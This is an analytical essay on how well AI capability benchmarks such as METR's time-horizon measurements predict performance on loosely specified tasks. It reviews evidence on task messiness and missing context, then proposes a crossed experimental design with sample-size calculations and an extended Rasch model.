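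Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. But progress was similar on messy and clean tasks. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

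Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have presented the results from the messier half of its tasks first, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. That is a fair warning against reading the headline figures as success rates for ordinary work. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so messiness is not the only reason for the low figure.

The 8-point effect, like a gap between tiers, compares different tasks, and many of the features have nothing to do with the description. It therefore doesn't estimate how much missing information lowers performance. Kwa and colleagues also note that they chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect.

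A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring the effect of missing context. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's own code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue took maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and models failed it in all 30 attempts. The maintainers already knew the project, but they may also have been better programmers, so context probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

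Models have improved much since then, but more recent evidence still points to a gap. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and research planning, for which the models had to gather context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

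*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. By contrast, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, describes agents that did more than their measured horizons suggested, completing very well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

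Together, these results suggest that success on well-specified tasks is a reasonable guide to whether models are improving at loosely specified ones, but a poor guide to how often they succeed. It is unknown how much of the drop in success comes from missing information, because the tasks and the scoring also change between tiers.

### A crossed design

Testers can isolate the effect of information by writing every task in every version and having every model attempt them all, but it is difficult to find one scoring rule that is fair to each version. Requiring a match with a reference program would fail sensible answers to a goal-only description, and scoring by investment returns on real prices rewards programs for staying invested longer. It is better to state the same checkable goal in every version and add a method for reaching it in the fuller ones.

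For trading, testers could simulate prices that tend to return to a fixed average and do not rise over time, so that simply staying invested earns nothing on average. Every version of a task would include the same sample of past prices and ask for a program that earns at least 80% as much as a reference rule on several thousand new simulated histories. The versions would differ only in what they add:

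- the reference rule in full
- the reference rule in full, in different words
- the reference rule without its numbers
- nothing

The reworded version shows how much scores change when the same information is worded differently. Each version should cover the same range of easy and hard price patterns.

The number of tasks depends on how often the versions give different results. Let l be the share of tasks that a model passes only with the full rule, and g the share that it passes only without it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

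$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{l+g-(l-g)^2}{(l-g)^2}$$

tasks. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 70%, with l = 0.16 and g = 0.06, that is about 165 tasks. A fall of 5 points with a similar amount of switching would need about 680. With separate tasks for each tier, detecting the 10-point fall would take about 290 tasks per tier, and the result would still mix the effect of information with that of the tasks.

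Testing whether one model loses 10 points more than another takes about 330 tasks, if the two models' losses are independent. A test that gave six models two attempts at each of four versions of 400 tasks would produce 19,200 programs, not many more than the 16,200 in AlphaForgeBench.

The 400 tasks have to be substantially different from one another. Kwa and colleagues weight similar tasks so that a family of n counts as √n, so 20 variations on one price pattern count as about 4.5 tasks. More attempts per task are a poor substitute for more varied tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

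The results could then go into an extended Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m - b_t - \delta_i - \gamma_{mi}$$

Here b is the difficulty of task t with the full rule, δ is the difficulty that version i adds for all models, and γ is any further difficulty it adds for model m. A change in the models' ranking between tiers appears in γ. If the γ terms don't improve predictions on new tasks, one ability per model is enough to explain the results.

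Testing six models could show that some depend more on detail in the specification than others, but it would take dozens of models from different developers to show that writing code and choosing rules are separate abilities in language models generally. Even with 50 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 between tiers would have a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.68. Testers could limit the work by using only the full and goal-only versions of each task, with one attempt at each. For 400 tasks, the 50 models would then write 40,000 programs in total.
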